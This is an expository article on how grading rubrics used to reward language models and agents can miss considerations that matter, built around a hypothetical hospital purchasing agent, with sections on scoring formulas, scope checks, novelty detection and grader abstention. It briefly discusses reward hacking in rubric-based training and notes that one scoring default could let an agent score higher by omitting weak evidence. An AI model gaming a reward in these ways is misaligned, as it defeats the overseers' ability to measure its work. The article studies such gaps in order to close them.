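# Detecting when a decision lies outside a grading rubric's intended coverage

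## What a grading rubric covers and what its score cannot show

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a piece of work or a decision. Teachers used rubrics long before anyone applied them to language models, and the idea has hardly changed. A rubric breaks one overall impression into smaller questions that different graders can answer in the same way. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as having criteria that are explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and worded so that another grader could check them and reach the same answer. A criterion may be graded on a scale or with a yes or no, and it may apply to the finished output or to the steps that led to it.

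A rubric's intended coverage is the kinds of decision, and the considerations within them, that its authors meant it to grade. Some decisions fall outside it. A coverage gap is a consideration that matters to the quality of a given decision but that no criterion addresses. A grader can still apply every criterion and compute a score when there is a gap, and the score will not show that the gap exists.

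### From criteria to a score, and from a score to a reward

The grader can be a person, but at the scale of AI training it is usually another language model, called a model grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to its model grader. The grader receives the original prompt, the response and a numbered list of criteria. For each criterion, it must return a short explanation and a true or false. If a criterion has several parts, all of them must hold, except that a list introduced by "such as" or "including" only gives examples. The instructions end by telling the grader to evaluate every item and add no other text. The reply therefore has a slot for each criterion but none for reporting something important that the list omits. A grader could mention an omission in one of its explanations, but the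 score depends only on the true or false values.

Each true or false is a verdict. Write $g_k = 1$ if the grader finds that criterion $k$ holds and $g_k = 0$ if not, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. The rubric score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the weight of the criteria a response meets by the rubric's total weight, so that scores stay comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. If all the weights are positive, the score lies between 0 and 1. The paper gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so a response that meets one essential and one optional criterion but fails an important one gets 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Some rubrics also contain penalty criteria with negative weights. For these, Mahmoud and colleagues award the weight when the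 fault is absent.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the model grader read the response alongside the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This method did somewhat better overall in their tests. Unlike the formula, it does not require the final rating to be calculated from the verdicts.

To train a model, developers use the score as a reward. Both groups used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a batch of responses to the same prompt (16 in each case), scores them, and adjusts the model to make the responses that beat the batch average more likely. *RUBAS* (2026) applies the same method to AI agents, systems that take actions such as searching, buying or sending messages. It scores an agent's whole trajectory, the record of what the agent did from start to finish, by grouping the criteria into dimensions, taking a weighted average within each dimension, and then taking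 a weighted average across dimensions. In all of these schemes, two responses in a batch with the same score are reinforced or discouraged equally, even if one is much worse for a reason outside the rubric.

### Judging a decision by how someone made it

Decision analysts mostly reject the idea that a rubric should grade decisions by their results. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example of such grading, in which a company judges its hiring decisions by whether the new employee performs well, regardless of how carefully or fairly it chose. In *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024) use the example of a driver who gets home safely after too many drinks, where the lucky outcome does not make driving a good decision. They argue that a person can know whether a decision is good when making it, by checking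 how they reached it.

Grading with a rubric is also practical when training an agent, because the training run needs a reward immediately and the outcome of a three-year supply contract won't be known for three years.

Spetzler and colleagues list six requirements for a good decision. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent writes a memo for each purchase, and a model grader checks the memo against six equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, one for each requirement.

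| Element | What it means | What the hospital's criterion asks |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The purpose of the decision, its scope, and the perspective behind it, including what the decision maker takes as given | Does the agent state the purpose, the scope and its assumptions? |
| Alternatives | Feasible courses of action that differ in ways that matter | Does it compare at least three real options? |
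| Information | Reliable facts that bear on the choice, with probabilities where the future is uncertain | Does it give sourced figures, with probabilities for its forecasts? |
| Values and trade-offs | What the decision maker wants, and how much of one good they would give up for another | Does it state what the hospital wants and what it would give up? |
| Reasoning | A defensible argument from the options, facts and values to a choice | Does the choice follow from the rest of the memo? |
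| Commitment to action | Follow-through, with the people who must carry out the choice involved early | Does it name who will act, and when? |

In O'Reilly's *The Requirements for Decision Quality*, alternatives, information and values form the "decision basis", and reasoning combines them. The Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) rates each of six elements from 0 to 100%, where 100% is the point beyond which more effort isn't worthwhile, and takes the lowest rating as the quality of the whole decision. The hospital's version is cruder in that it uses a weighted average, which lets a strong element make up for a weak one. This difference doesn't affect the case that follows.

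### Two decisions with the same score

The rubric's writers expected most of the agent's decisions, such as which gloves to buy, how many infusion pumps to order, and whether to accept a price increase. Then another company offers an AI agent that will renegotiate the hospital's supply contracts around the clock. That agent needs standing authority, meaning it can agree to new terms in the hospital's name without asking each time. Nobody considered this kind of decision when writing the rubric.

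Decision A grants the authority but lets the hospital revoke it in 30 days. Decision B grants the same authority to the same company, for the same fee and expected savings, but the hospital cannot revoke it. The hospital gets nothing in return for the lock-in. If the outside agent starts agreeing to bad terms, the hospital can stop it within a month under A but has no way to stop it under B. B is clearly the worse decision, and a reviewer could tell that on the day the purchasing agent makes it, before anything has gone wrong.

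Each memo states its purpose (cheaper supplies), scope (consumables, not drugs) and assumptions. Each compares three options, cites its figures, sets out what the hospital values, reasons soundly from these to its choice, and names the manager who will sign on Monday. The memos differ in one clause of the contract terms. Both meet all six criteria, so both score 6/6, or 1.0.

If anything, the sixth criterion wrongly favors a grant that nobody can take back, because such a grant looks like the firmer commitment. Someone trained in decision analysis might also not think to ask about revocability, because Ron Howard, one of the field's leading figures, defined a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Princeton University's *What is a decision?* dates the phrase to 1966, and *Introduction to Decision Analysis* opens with the same definition and illustrates it with company contracting.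 On this view, a plan becomes a decision only when it is irrevocable. Irrevocability is therefore not an obvious thing to grade decisions on, even though some everyday commitments are far easier to get out of than others.

### Why the verdicts cannot reveal the gap

The argument is short, but it is worth going through slowly because so much depends on it.

1. The grader reads a decision $d$ and returns six verdicts, $g(d) = (g_1, \dots, g_6)$.
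2. The score is some function $F$ of those verdicts: $R(d) = F(g(d))$. The weighted average is one such function, and there are many others.
3. The grader returns the same verdicts for both decisions: $g(A) = g(B) = (1,1,1,1,1,1)$.
4. A function gives the same output for the same input. So $F(g(A)) = F(g(B))$, whatever $F$ is.

Changing the weights or the scoring formula will therefore not distinguish A from B, because this only recombines what the grader found on the listed criteria, and those findings are the same for both. Researchers have proposed several new formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when a response fails any essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of how the criteria depend on one another and adjusts their scores accordingly. These proposals address a real problem, which is that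 a response can fail an important criterion and make up the points on trivial ones, but they still use only the findings that A and B share.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives some direct evidence that a score cannot reflect what its criteria leave out. It proposes a formula that groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if all of its criteria are met. The experimenters edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. One edit added a recommendation for a risky test that the patient did not need. Under the ordinary weighted sum, the reward rose by 0.3 points, while a harmless paraphrase moved it by about one point. No criterion forbade the test, so the answer lost no credit for recommending it. Grouping the same criteria, word for word, lowered the reward by 1.4 points, which is not much more than the paraphrase effect. The paper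 explains that "conjunction acts only on what the criteria name". The reward fell substantially, by 5.8 points, only in the full version of the method, which adds a "failure clause" to each group describing something that voids the group's credit. A model had to write these clauses, so the improvement came from information that the original criteria did not contain.

The same argument applies to a detector, meaning any procedure that is supposed to flag cases that may contain a coverage gap. A good detector should flag both A and B, because revocability matters to the quality of both, even though A happens to get it right. It should not flag a decision like C, in which the agent reorders gloves from the usual supplier, meets all six criteria, and leaves out nothing that matters. But $g(C)$ is also six ones, so a detector that uses only the verdicts must flag all three decisions or none. If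 it flagged every perfect score, the hospital would get too many flags on routine decisions that its agent handled well.

Six yes-or-no criteria allow $2^6 = 64$ patterns of verdicts. However many decisions the agent makes, each one fits one of these patterns, and all decisions with the same pattern get the same score.

*CARMO* (2024), which argues for writing fresh criteria for each prompt, contains a more general theorem. It treats each criterion and the true quality of a response as numerical quantities that vary from case to case. The theorem states that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some "true quality" has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them, so the best prediction from such a sum is no better than guessing the average each time. The proof is geometric. A finite set of criteria spans only finitely many dimensions in the space of all such quantities, so if cases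 can vary in more ways than that, some quality measure is at right angles to every criterion.

The theorem shows only that a bad case exists, and the quality measure it constructs might be one that no hospital would care about. It also covers only weighted sums, while the argument from identical verdicts covers every formula. The theorem adds to that argument by showing that, in principle, lengthening the list never eliminates the problem. How often the problem occurs in real rubrics is an empirical question.

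The argument from identical verdicts applies only when the verdicts are exactly the same. If the grader reports probabilities instead of yes or no, it might put "reasoning" at 0.97 for A and 0.91 for B because something about B lowers its confidence. A detector could use that difference, but there may not always be one. The argument also doesn't apply to the single overall rating that Gunjal and colleagues tried, since a grader that rates the memo directly can react to the clause about revocation. The argument still shows that a detector needs information beyond the verdicts. That information could come from the kind of decision, the grader's uncertainty, disagreement between graders, an overall judgment by a grader that has never seen the rubric, or a person.

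### Does "frame" already cover it?

An obvious objection is that the third step is false because the rubric does cover revocability, under "frame". Spetzler and colleagues include in the frame what the decision leaves in and out, and they note that a broad frame may have a long time horizon. An agent that hands over authority without considering how to get it back has arguably framed the problem too narrowly. One could make a similar case from other elements. A revocable contract is an obvious alternative to an irrevocable one, and the termination clause surely counts as relevant information, which Spetzler and colleagues define as anything that one should know and that is material to the choice.

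This objection is correct for some graders. If a grader fails B on "frame", then $g(B) = (0,1,1,1,1,1)$, B scores 5/6 (about 0.83), and the argument above does not apply to that grader.

The criterion is whether the agent states the purpose, the scope and its assumptions, and in B it does. A grader who fails B has added a sensible requirement from its own knowledge, that the scope of a delegation must include the way out. An equally careful grader could pass B, and nothing in the rubric's text would show that either had misread it. Every grader sees the same text but may read different requirements into it.

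A model grader may not reveal which reading it has chosen. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how language models settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the discussion that people would usually have about it. The paper is conceptual, with case studies, and does not measure how graders read rubrics, but a rubric that uses the word "frame" and then allows only a true-or-false answer seems likely to produce this effect. Even when the grader interprets "frame" to include revocability, the resulting 0.83 is the same score that a memo would get for not stating its assumptions, so someone would have to read the explanation to learn that the rubric lacks a criterion.

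The objection would also defeat the rubric's purpose. If "frame" includes everything a sensible person would have considered, no consideration can fall outside the rubric, and the criterion amounts to "the decision is good", which is the overall impression the rubric was supposed to break into parts. Limited evidence suggests that such broad criteria do not ensure coverage. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model with the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as "response contains correct information", which in principle cover nearly every mistake a model could make. It did worse than models trained with criteria written for each prompt. They attribute this to the specific requirements and common failures that generic criteria miss. The result is consistent with that explanation, though their experiment did not isolate it.

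Perhaps the fairest rule is to count a consideration as covered if the text names it or if graders reliably read it into the text. One can test this by changing only the revocation clause in the memo for A and checking whether the verdict on "frame" flips, and whether it flips for every grader. In the hospital example, we assume that the verdict does not flip.

### What a coverage gap is not

A coverage gap is one of several problems a rubric score can have, and the others need different fixes. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric failures into nine types, based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. The type closest to a coverage gap is "missing criteria", which a reviewer checks for by listing the requirements that the prompt implies and seeing whether any criterion covers each one. A rubric for "write a 200-word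 email with a subject line" that grades only tone and grammar fails this check. "Coverage gap" is the broader category, because the hospital's rubric has a gap but might well pass the check. A request to cut supply costs doesn't mention revocation, so the reviewer would have to think of it unprompted, which the rubric's writers failed to do.

Aich and colleagues do not apply the label to a vague criterion, which mentions a requirement but words it loosely. If the hospital's list had included "the contract terms are appropriate", it would have covered revocation, but graders would disagree about what counts as appropriate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues divide loose wording into ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, and vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. Better wording can fix both, but it can't fix a gap, because the rubric has no wording there to improve.

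In an unstated trade-off, the rubric lists everything that matters, but two criteria conflict and nobody wrote down which should take priority. The agent could spend another month gathering prices, which helps "information", or sign before a discount runs out, which helps "commitment to action". The formula will resolve the conflict using the weights, whether or not the rubric's writers meant them as rates of exchange. The fourth element, "values and trade-offs", does not help here because it covers trade-offs between the things the hospital wants, not between the criteria themselves. Some of the experiments on graders that decline to give a verdict concern unstated trade-offs, so one should be careful about applying their results to gaps.

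Poorly chosen weights cause a milder form of the same problem. In the 60 expert-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues examined, a response that failed only the lowest-weighted core criterion would still keep about 95% of the score on average. A panel of simulated experts decided which criteria were core. A coverage gap affects the score exactly as a zero-weight criterion would, but a zero-weight criterion still produces a verdict that someone can look up.

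The next problem is missing evidence. Suppose the hospital does add a criterion on revocation, but the agent leaves the termination clause out of its memo. The grader can't apply the criterion from the memo alone, and the remedy is to fetch the contract. In B, by contrast, the memo includes the clause but no criterion covers it.

Finally, the grader can reach the wrong verdict even when the criterion is sound and the evidence is there. Mahmoud and colleagues separate these errors from flaws in the rubric by giving the same responses and criteria to a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in each field. In more than 53,000 cases during training, a grader gave credit that the whole panel refused. The most common mistake, about a third of the total,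 was to accept half of a two-part requirement. Better graders make fewer of these errors, but they do not fix a gap in the rubric. Even a perfect grader would give B six ones, because those are the correct verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that omissions in the rubric still did harm under the stronger grader.

These categories are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. When Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics and asked a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to name the fault, it was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as healthy. So a model asked what is wrong with a rubric will probably name a fault even when there is none.

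### Omissions that the authors intended

The example so far assumes that the writers of the hospital's rubric never thought about revocability, but they may have left it out on purpose. The legal department may already check every contract's termination clause before signing, so a seventh criterion would only repeat its work. Or the rubric's writers may have wanted a short list that graders could apply consistently, and accepted that it would not catch everything. Revocability would still matter to the quality of B, and no criterion would address it, so the omission would still be a coverage gap by the definition. But the writers would have chosen that gap, relying on another safeguard or a considered judgment, and they would learn nothing new from a flag.

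A rubric that omits a criterion deliberately would have the same wording as one that omits it by oversight, so studying the criteria will not show which omissions were oversights. Finding out requires a record of what the authors decided to exclude and why, or asking the authors themselves.

Suppose the authors did discuss revocability, but left it out because the hospital could cancel every purchase its agent made at that time. That was right for gloves and infusion pumps, but the assumption fails for a decision to give another company's agent standing authority. A note reading "revocability: considered, not needed" would then be worse than no note, because it would lead a reviewer to ignore the one flag that mattered. A useful record of exclusions has to include the reason for each ("every purchase is cancellable"), so that someone can check whether it still holds for the decision at hand.

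## Checking whether a decision is of a kind the rubric was written for

If a note explains that the hospital's rubric left out revocability because "every purchase is cancellable", it also shows that the rubric is meant for cancellable purchases. A pipeline can use such a statement to check a decision before grading it. The check takes the decision, a written statement of the rubric's scope and the cases its authors worked from, and returns "within scope" or "unfamiliar". Because the check uses the decision itself and not the verdicts, it can still flag an unfamiliar decision when the verdicts are identical.

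The idea comes from two older research fields. One is open-set recognition, which began with the observation that a classifier trained on a fixed list of classes will assign any input, however strange, to one of them. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) credits Scheirer and colleagues with first formalising the problem. Their central quantity is open space risk, which *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) describes as the share of the region a classifier assigns to known classes that lies far from every known example. To keep this risk low, a classifier must decline to label inputs far from the known examples, including some it would have labelled correctly.

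Out-of-distribution detection is a similar task: determining whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trace its deep-learning form to 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating low confidence in the top label as a sign of such an input. Other researchers instead measured distance in a network's internal features, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) used the distance to the $k$-th closest training example.

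Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods for flagging decisions outside a rubric's scope. The evidence below comes from chatbots, code checkers and reward models.

### Comparing the decision with a scope statement

In the simplest version, a model reads the scope statement and the decision and judges whether the decision fits the statement. The result depends heavily on the statement's wording. "Purchasing decisions" would probably include the delegation contract, since the hospital is buying a service. "One-off purchases of goods, each of which the hospital can cancel" would exclude it, because a grant of standing authority is neither one-off nor a purchase of goods. The words "one-off purchases of goods" would exclude it even if the rubric's writers had never thought about revocability. The main advantage of a scope statement is that it can exclude a decision without naming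 the consideration that the rubric lacks. The drawback is that a narrow statement also excludes decisions that the rubric would have graded well.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, tested a similar check on chatbots. They had GPT-4o write pairs of texts, each containing a developer's instructions on what the chatbot was for and a user's request. On 17,201 test pairs, GPT-4o mini caught 99% of the off-topic requests without having seen any examples, and 95% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. Among methods that compared embeddings (numerical representations of the texts), a nearest-neighbour method caught 63% and a simple similarity threshold caught 42%.

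The nearest-neighbour method had only six examples to work with, three on-topic and three off-topic, so that result is weaker evidence for having a model read the scope than it looks. The requests were also easy, such as asking a healthcare policy chatbot for a Python program. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models missed about 12% of plainly out-of-scope questions on average, but 71% of those reworded to resemble in-scope ones. The hospital's agent writes every memo in the same purchasing format, which may have some of the same effect even though the agent isn't trying to disguise anything.

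Models can miss a mismatch even when it is explicit. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models true statements about the wrong year, place or entity, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 for a question about 2015. On 200 questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of these statements as out of scope, although each one stated its scope. The models were fairly small (8 to 32 billion parameters), and stronger ones may do better. Even when the models correctly judged a statement out of scope, they chose the wrong answer it supported 20.3% of the time. They answered the question and judged the scope in separate tasks, so the result doesn't show that a model would ignore its own warning. It is still a reason to have the pipeline withhold the score when the scope check fails, rather than rely on the grader to notice the mismatch again.

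The nearest thing to a scope check on rubrics is a prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) that has a model decide whether a judge could "meaningfully score" a response to a given request on a given rubric. A rubric counts as relevant if a response could demonstrably succeed or fail on it. All six of the hospital's criteria are relevant to the delegation memo by this test, since a memo about delegation can state its assumptions or fail to. The prompt would catch a poetry rubric applied to a contract, but it doesn't check whether applicable criteria leave anything out.

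### Measuring the distance from known cases

The other method needs no scope statement. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Write $E(x)$ for the embedding of a decision $x$, and $N_k(x)$ for the $k$ known cases closest to it. The novelty score is the average distance to those cases:

$$D_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n \in N_k(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(E(x), E(n))\bigr).$$

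When two embeddings point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the distance between them is 0. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) use this formula in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) takes the same kind of average but uses straight-line distance.

The score needs a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets it at a chosen percentile of the known cases' own neighbour distances. Suppose the hospital has 100 past purchases and sets $k = 3$. It computes each purchase's average distance to the three closest of the other 99, and the 95th percentile of these averages is 0.21. Three new decisions then arrive (the distances are invented).

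| New decision | Distances to the three closest cases | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder gloves | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 | 0.07 | Within scope |
| Grant standing authority, with no way to revoke it | 0.14, 0.18, 0.19 | 0.17 | Within scope |
| Buy medicinal leeches for the surgeons | 0.31, 0.36, 0.38 | 0.35 | Unfamiliar |

The threshold is set to flag roughly 5% of ordinary purchases. This doesn't determine what share of strange purchases it will catch, which depends on where they fall.

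Ievtushenko and colleagues show how much novelty detection depends on the method and the number of neighbours used. They worked with pairs of C and C++ functions, one containing a security flaw and the other its repaired version, and held back whole projects, the newest flaws, and unfamiliar kinds of repair. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result, 0.739, came from using a single nearest neighbour. With 100 neighbours, the best result was 0.598. A method that summarises the known cases by their overall spread, rather than comparing individual neighbours, reached only 0.547 because the known code formed many separate clusters. A hospital's purchases probably form separate clusters too, such as gloves and scanners, so a small number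 of neighbours, $k$, seems the sensible starting point.

### How graders do on unfamiliar inputs

A novelty flag is useful only if graders do worse on unfamiliar inputs, which they mostly do. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that nearly all the trained model graders it examined were less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training. Reward models, which are trained to score responses directly, also do worse on unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that picked the better of two English summaries 72.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 64.4% when they translated the source texts and summaries into other European languages. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a reward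 model agreed with a trusted one on 75.9% of comparisons between familiar responses, but on only 58.1% of comparisons between unfamiliar ones.

A grader still returns a score when a decision is of a kind the rubric wasn't written for, and that score may look ordinary. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) gave a language-model scorer answers that had each been written for a different question about the same skill. The scorer gave them lower marks, which the paper reasonably counts as a success. But the average was 2.38 on a scale that starts at 1, and only 13.2% got the minimum, so someone reading a 2.38 could not tell whether the answer was mismatched or just weak.

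Distance predicts these failures only loosely. When Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted their test items into ten groups by distance from the training data, a classifier's accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest, which is no better than chance. But the newest flaws were the farthest from the training data on average, and the classifier was still more accurate on them (57.4%) than on code from unseen projects (51.7%), which was somewhat closer. Distance had an AUROC of only 0.593 for ranking individual items by their risk of error.

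In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the reward for unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a penalty from the reward where the network predicts poorly. When they used this to choose among 512 attempts at each of a set of school mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. The penalty works there because a bizarre solution to a school problem is usually wrong. In the hospital case, it would mark down the leeches for being unusual, so it seems better to flag unfamiliar responses than to penalize them.

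### Unfamiliar is not the same as uncovered

These results all concern whether a grader has seen something similar before. A familiar decision can still fall into a gap in the rubric's coverage, and the rubric can cover a decision unlike any the grader has seen.

| | Criteria cover everything that matters | Something that matters has no criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar decision** | Reordering gloves. No flag, correctly. | Granting irrevocable authority in a memo that reads like ordinary purchasing. No flag, and the gap goes unnoticed. |
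| **Unfamiliar decision** | Buying leeches, where the usual six questions are enough. A false alarm. | Selling spare ventilators abroad, where no criterion asks about export law. A flag, correctly. |

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that closely matches this table, though it did not involve rubrics. They wanted language-model services to turn away requests outside their remit. One detector they tried used nearest-neighbour distance in a model's internal representations, with a threshold set using only known inputs.

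| Known inputs | New inputs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Translation data from another dataset | 98% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 67% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | 9% |
| The same 38 kinds | Paraphrases of requests of those kinds | 73% |
| Film-review sentences | More film-review sentences | 5% |

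The banking rows are the worrying ones. The detector flagged new kinds of request in familiar language barely more often than ordinary inputs, but it flagged familiar requests in different words most of the time. The first result resembles the delegation contract case, and the second resembles the leeches case. The match isn't exact, since a new kind of banking request need not involve a missing criterion, but it suggests that using distance could produce both of the table's errors at high rates.

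*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes background shifts from semantic shifts. In a background shift, features irrelevant to the correct label change, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews. In a semantic shift, what determines the label changes, for example when a new class appears. A rubric's owner cares mainly about semantic shifts, and embeddings may be poorly suited to finding them. *Position* (2025), which argues that text embeddings should capture implicit meaning, reports that current embeddings far outperform a simple word-matching baseline on surface meaning but gain much less on tasks that depend on what a text implies. When a contract leaves the hospital unable to reverse its decision, a reader often has to infer this from several clauses, none of which sounds alarming.

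A better distance measure may not fix this. Li, Lu and colleagues showed that in image classifiers, only a few of the dimensions in a network's features separate any particular kind of unfamiliar image from the familiar ones, and the rest add noise. Keeping only the useful dimensions raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the dimensions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others. So even if some direction in the hospital's embeddings corresponds to "hard to undo", someone would have to suspect that revocability matters before they could pick it out, and by then they could just add the criterion to the rubric.

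Far novelty is easier to catch than near novelty, but the newsgroup row shows that it can still be missed. Those new inputs tended to lie farther out than the known ones, with an AUROC of 0.80, but none crossed the threshold. Perhaps newsgroup posts vary so much that the threshold was already very far out. A hospital that buys everything from gloves to scanners could have the same problem. Detection also depends on the task. With the threshold set for 95% true positives, *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cut the false positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation dataset, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on a translation dataset. An average over easy and hard cases would hide this, so it helps to report results by degree of novelty, as *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) does with four grades from "close" to "very far" (the last being gibberish).

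A grader's own confidence is also least helpful in cases of near novelty. LeVine and colleagues made summaries gradually stranger by replacing, inserting or deleting words at random. At first the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, and its confidence dropped to match only once the text was badly garbled. The delegation memo is fluent and in the standard format, so it is a case of near novelty.

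A rubric can have gaps even for familiar decisions. Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps are a poor buy because only the manufacturer can repair them, and no criterion covers repairs. Every pump purchase among the known cases has the same gap, so the next one will be close to them. Measuring its distance from those cases cannot reveal what the rubric's writers overlooked in all of them. Retrieving similar cases to write a new rubric, as *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) does, may have the same problem if the old rubrics didn't cover repairs.

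A pipeline can run both checks, but the order matters. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a design that saves money by running a cheap classifier first and calling a language model only when the classifier is uncertain. If the hospital used distance as the first step in this design, the delegation memo would pass that step at 0.17 and the model would never compare it with the scope statement. Supply contract decisions are rare and expensive enough that the hospital can afford to have a model check every one against the scope statement.

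## Letting a grader say the rubric does not settle the case

A scope check works from a general description of the rubric's purpose. The grader reads the memo more closely, so it may notice a problem that the scope check missed, but most grading prompts give it no way to report one. One remedy is to let the grader abstain, which means explicitly declining to give a verdict or score. It can abstain on a single criterion because it can't tell whether the memo meets it, or on the whole rubric because the criteria leave out something that matters. Only abstention on the whole rubric can reveal a coverage gap, and most published work is about other kinds of abstention.

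### Abstaining on one criterion

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for grading with rubrics. For each criterion, the model grader can answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". Under the default prompt, the grader should use "cannot assess" rarely, for problems such as a missing attachment or garbled text. It should not use that answer when it can make a reasonable inference, or when the submission simply fails the criterion.

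Someone must then choose how an abstention affects the score. Suppose the hospital's agent cites a price list but fails to attach it. The grader finds that the memo meets five criteria and abstains on the "information" criterion. The software offers four settings for handling abstentions, two of which have the same effect here.

| Setting | What happens to the criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skip (the default) | It drops out of the total | 5/5 = 1.00 |
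| Partial | It earns half credit | 5.5/6 = 0.92 |
| Zero, or fail | It earns nothing | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Under the default, the memo scores 1.0, the same as it would with a complete price list attached. Because the score doesn't show that the grader abstained, a pipeline has to record the abstention separately if anyone is to act on it. The default could also cause a problem in training, where an agent might score higher by leaving out a weak attachment than by including it.

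"Cannot assess" also covers several different situations. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade law exams, argues for distinguishing four states: not met, not applicable, uncertain, and check failed. "Check failed" means a fault in the grading system, such as the grader quoting a passage that does not appear in the answer. Nagl says it should trigger another run, an abstention or a human check, but never a deduction. "Not applicable" fits a case where only one company makes an antivenom and the rubric asks the hospital's agent to compare three real options, since no additional document would make that comparison possible.

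A grader who marks a criterion "not applicable" still has to decide how to calculate the total. In Nagl's example, a legal question worth four points determines whether a second question, worth six, arises. A student who argues defensibly that it doesn't arise can earn at most four points out of ten, which penalises a legitimate answer. If the examiner rescales the total to four, the student can get full marks for a shorter answer. Nagl concludes that the examiner needs a rule for comparing the two routes. The same problem arises with the antivenom memo. A grader who gives it 5/6 penalises the agent for a market with one seller, while one who gives it 5/5 assumes that the missing comparison would have gone well.

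None of this helps with the delegation contract. Every criterion applies to both the memo for decision A, the revocable version, and the memo for decision B, the irrevocable version. Both memos contain the evidence for each criterion, so a good grader should not abstain on any of them. Telling the grader to be more cautious would only produce abstentions on "information" or "reasoning", even though both memos are fine on those criteria.

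*Autorubric*'s design makes a gap even harder to notice. It sends each criterion to the grader in a separate call, with an instruction not to let the submission's overall quality affect the verdict. This is a sensible precaution against halo effects, where a good impression on one criterion raises the verdicts on others. But no call contains the whole list, so the grader cannot detect that the list is incomplete. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their framework assumes a well-designed rubric.

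### Asking about the whole rubric

The pipeline therefore needs another call that shows the grader the memo, all the criteria, and any record of considerations the authors deliberately left out. The prompt could have five steps.

1. List up to five considerations that would change a careful reviewer's opinion of this decision.
2. For each one, quote the words of the criterion that covers it, or write "none".
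3. For each "none", look in the record of exclusions. If the consideration is there, say whether the authors' reason for excluding it still holds for this decision.
4. For each one that remains, imagine the same decision with only that consideration changed. Say whether it would be clearly better or worse while every verdict stayed the same.
5. Answer "nothing important left out", "left out:" followed by the consideration, or "cannot tell from this memo".

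The second step requires a quotation because a grader could otherwise stretch a broad word such as "frame" to cover anything. The fourth step recreates the comparison between A and B, which showed that revocability matters. The last answer in step five lets the grader distinguish missing evidence from a missing criterion.

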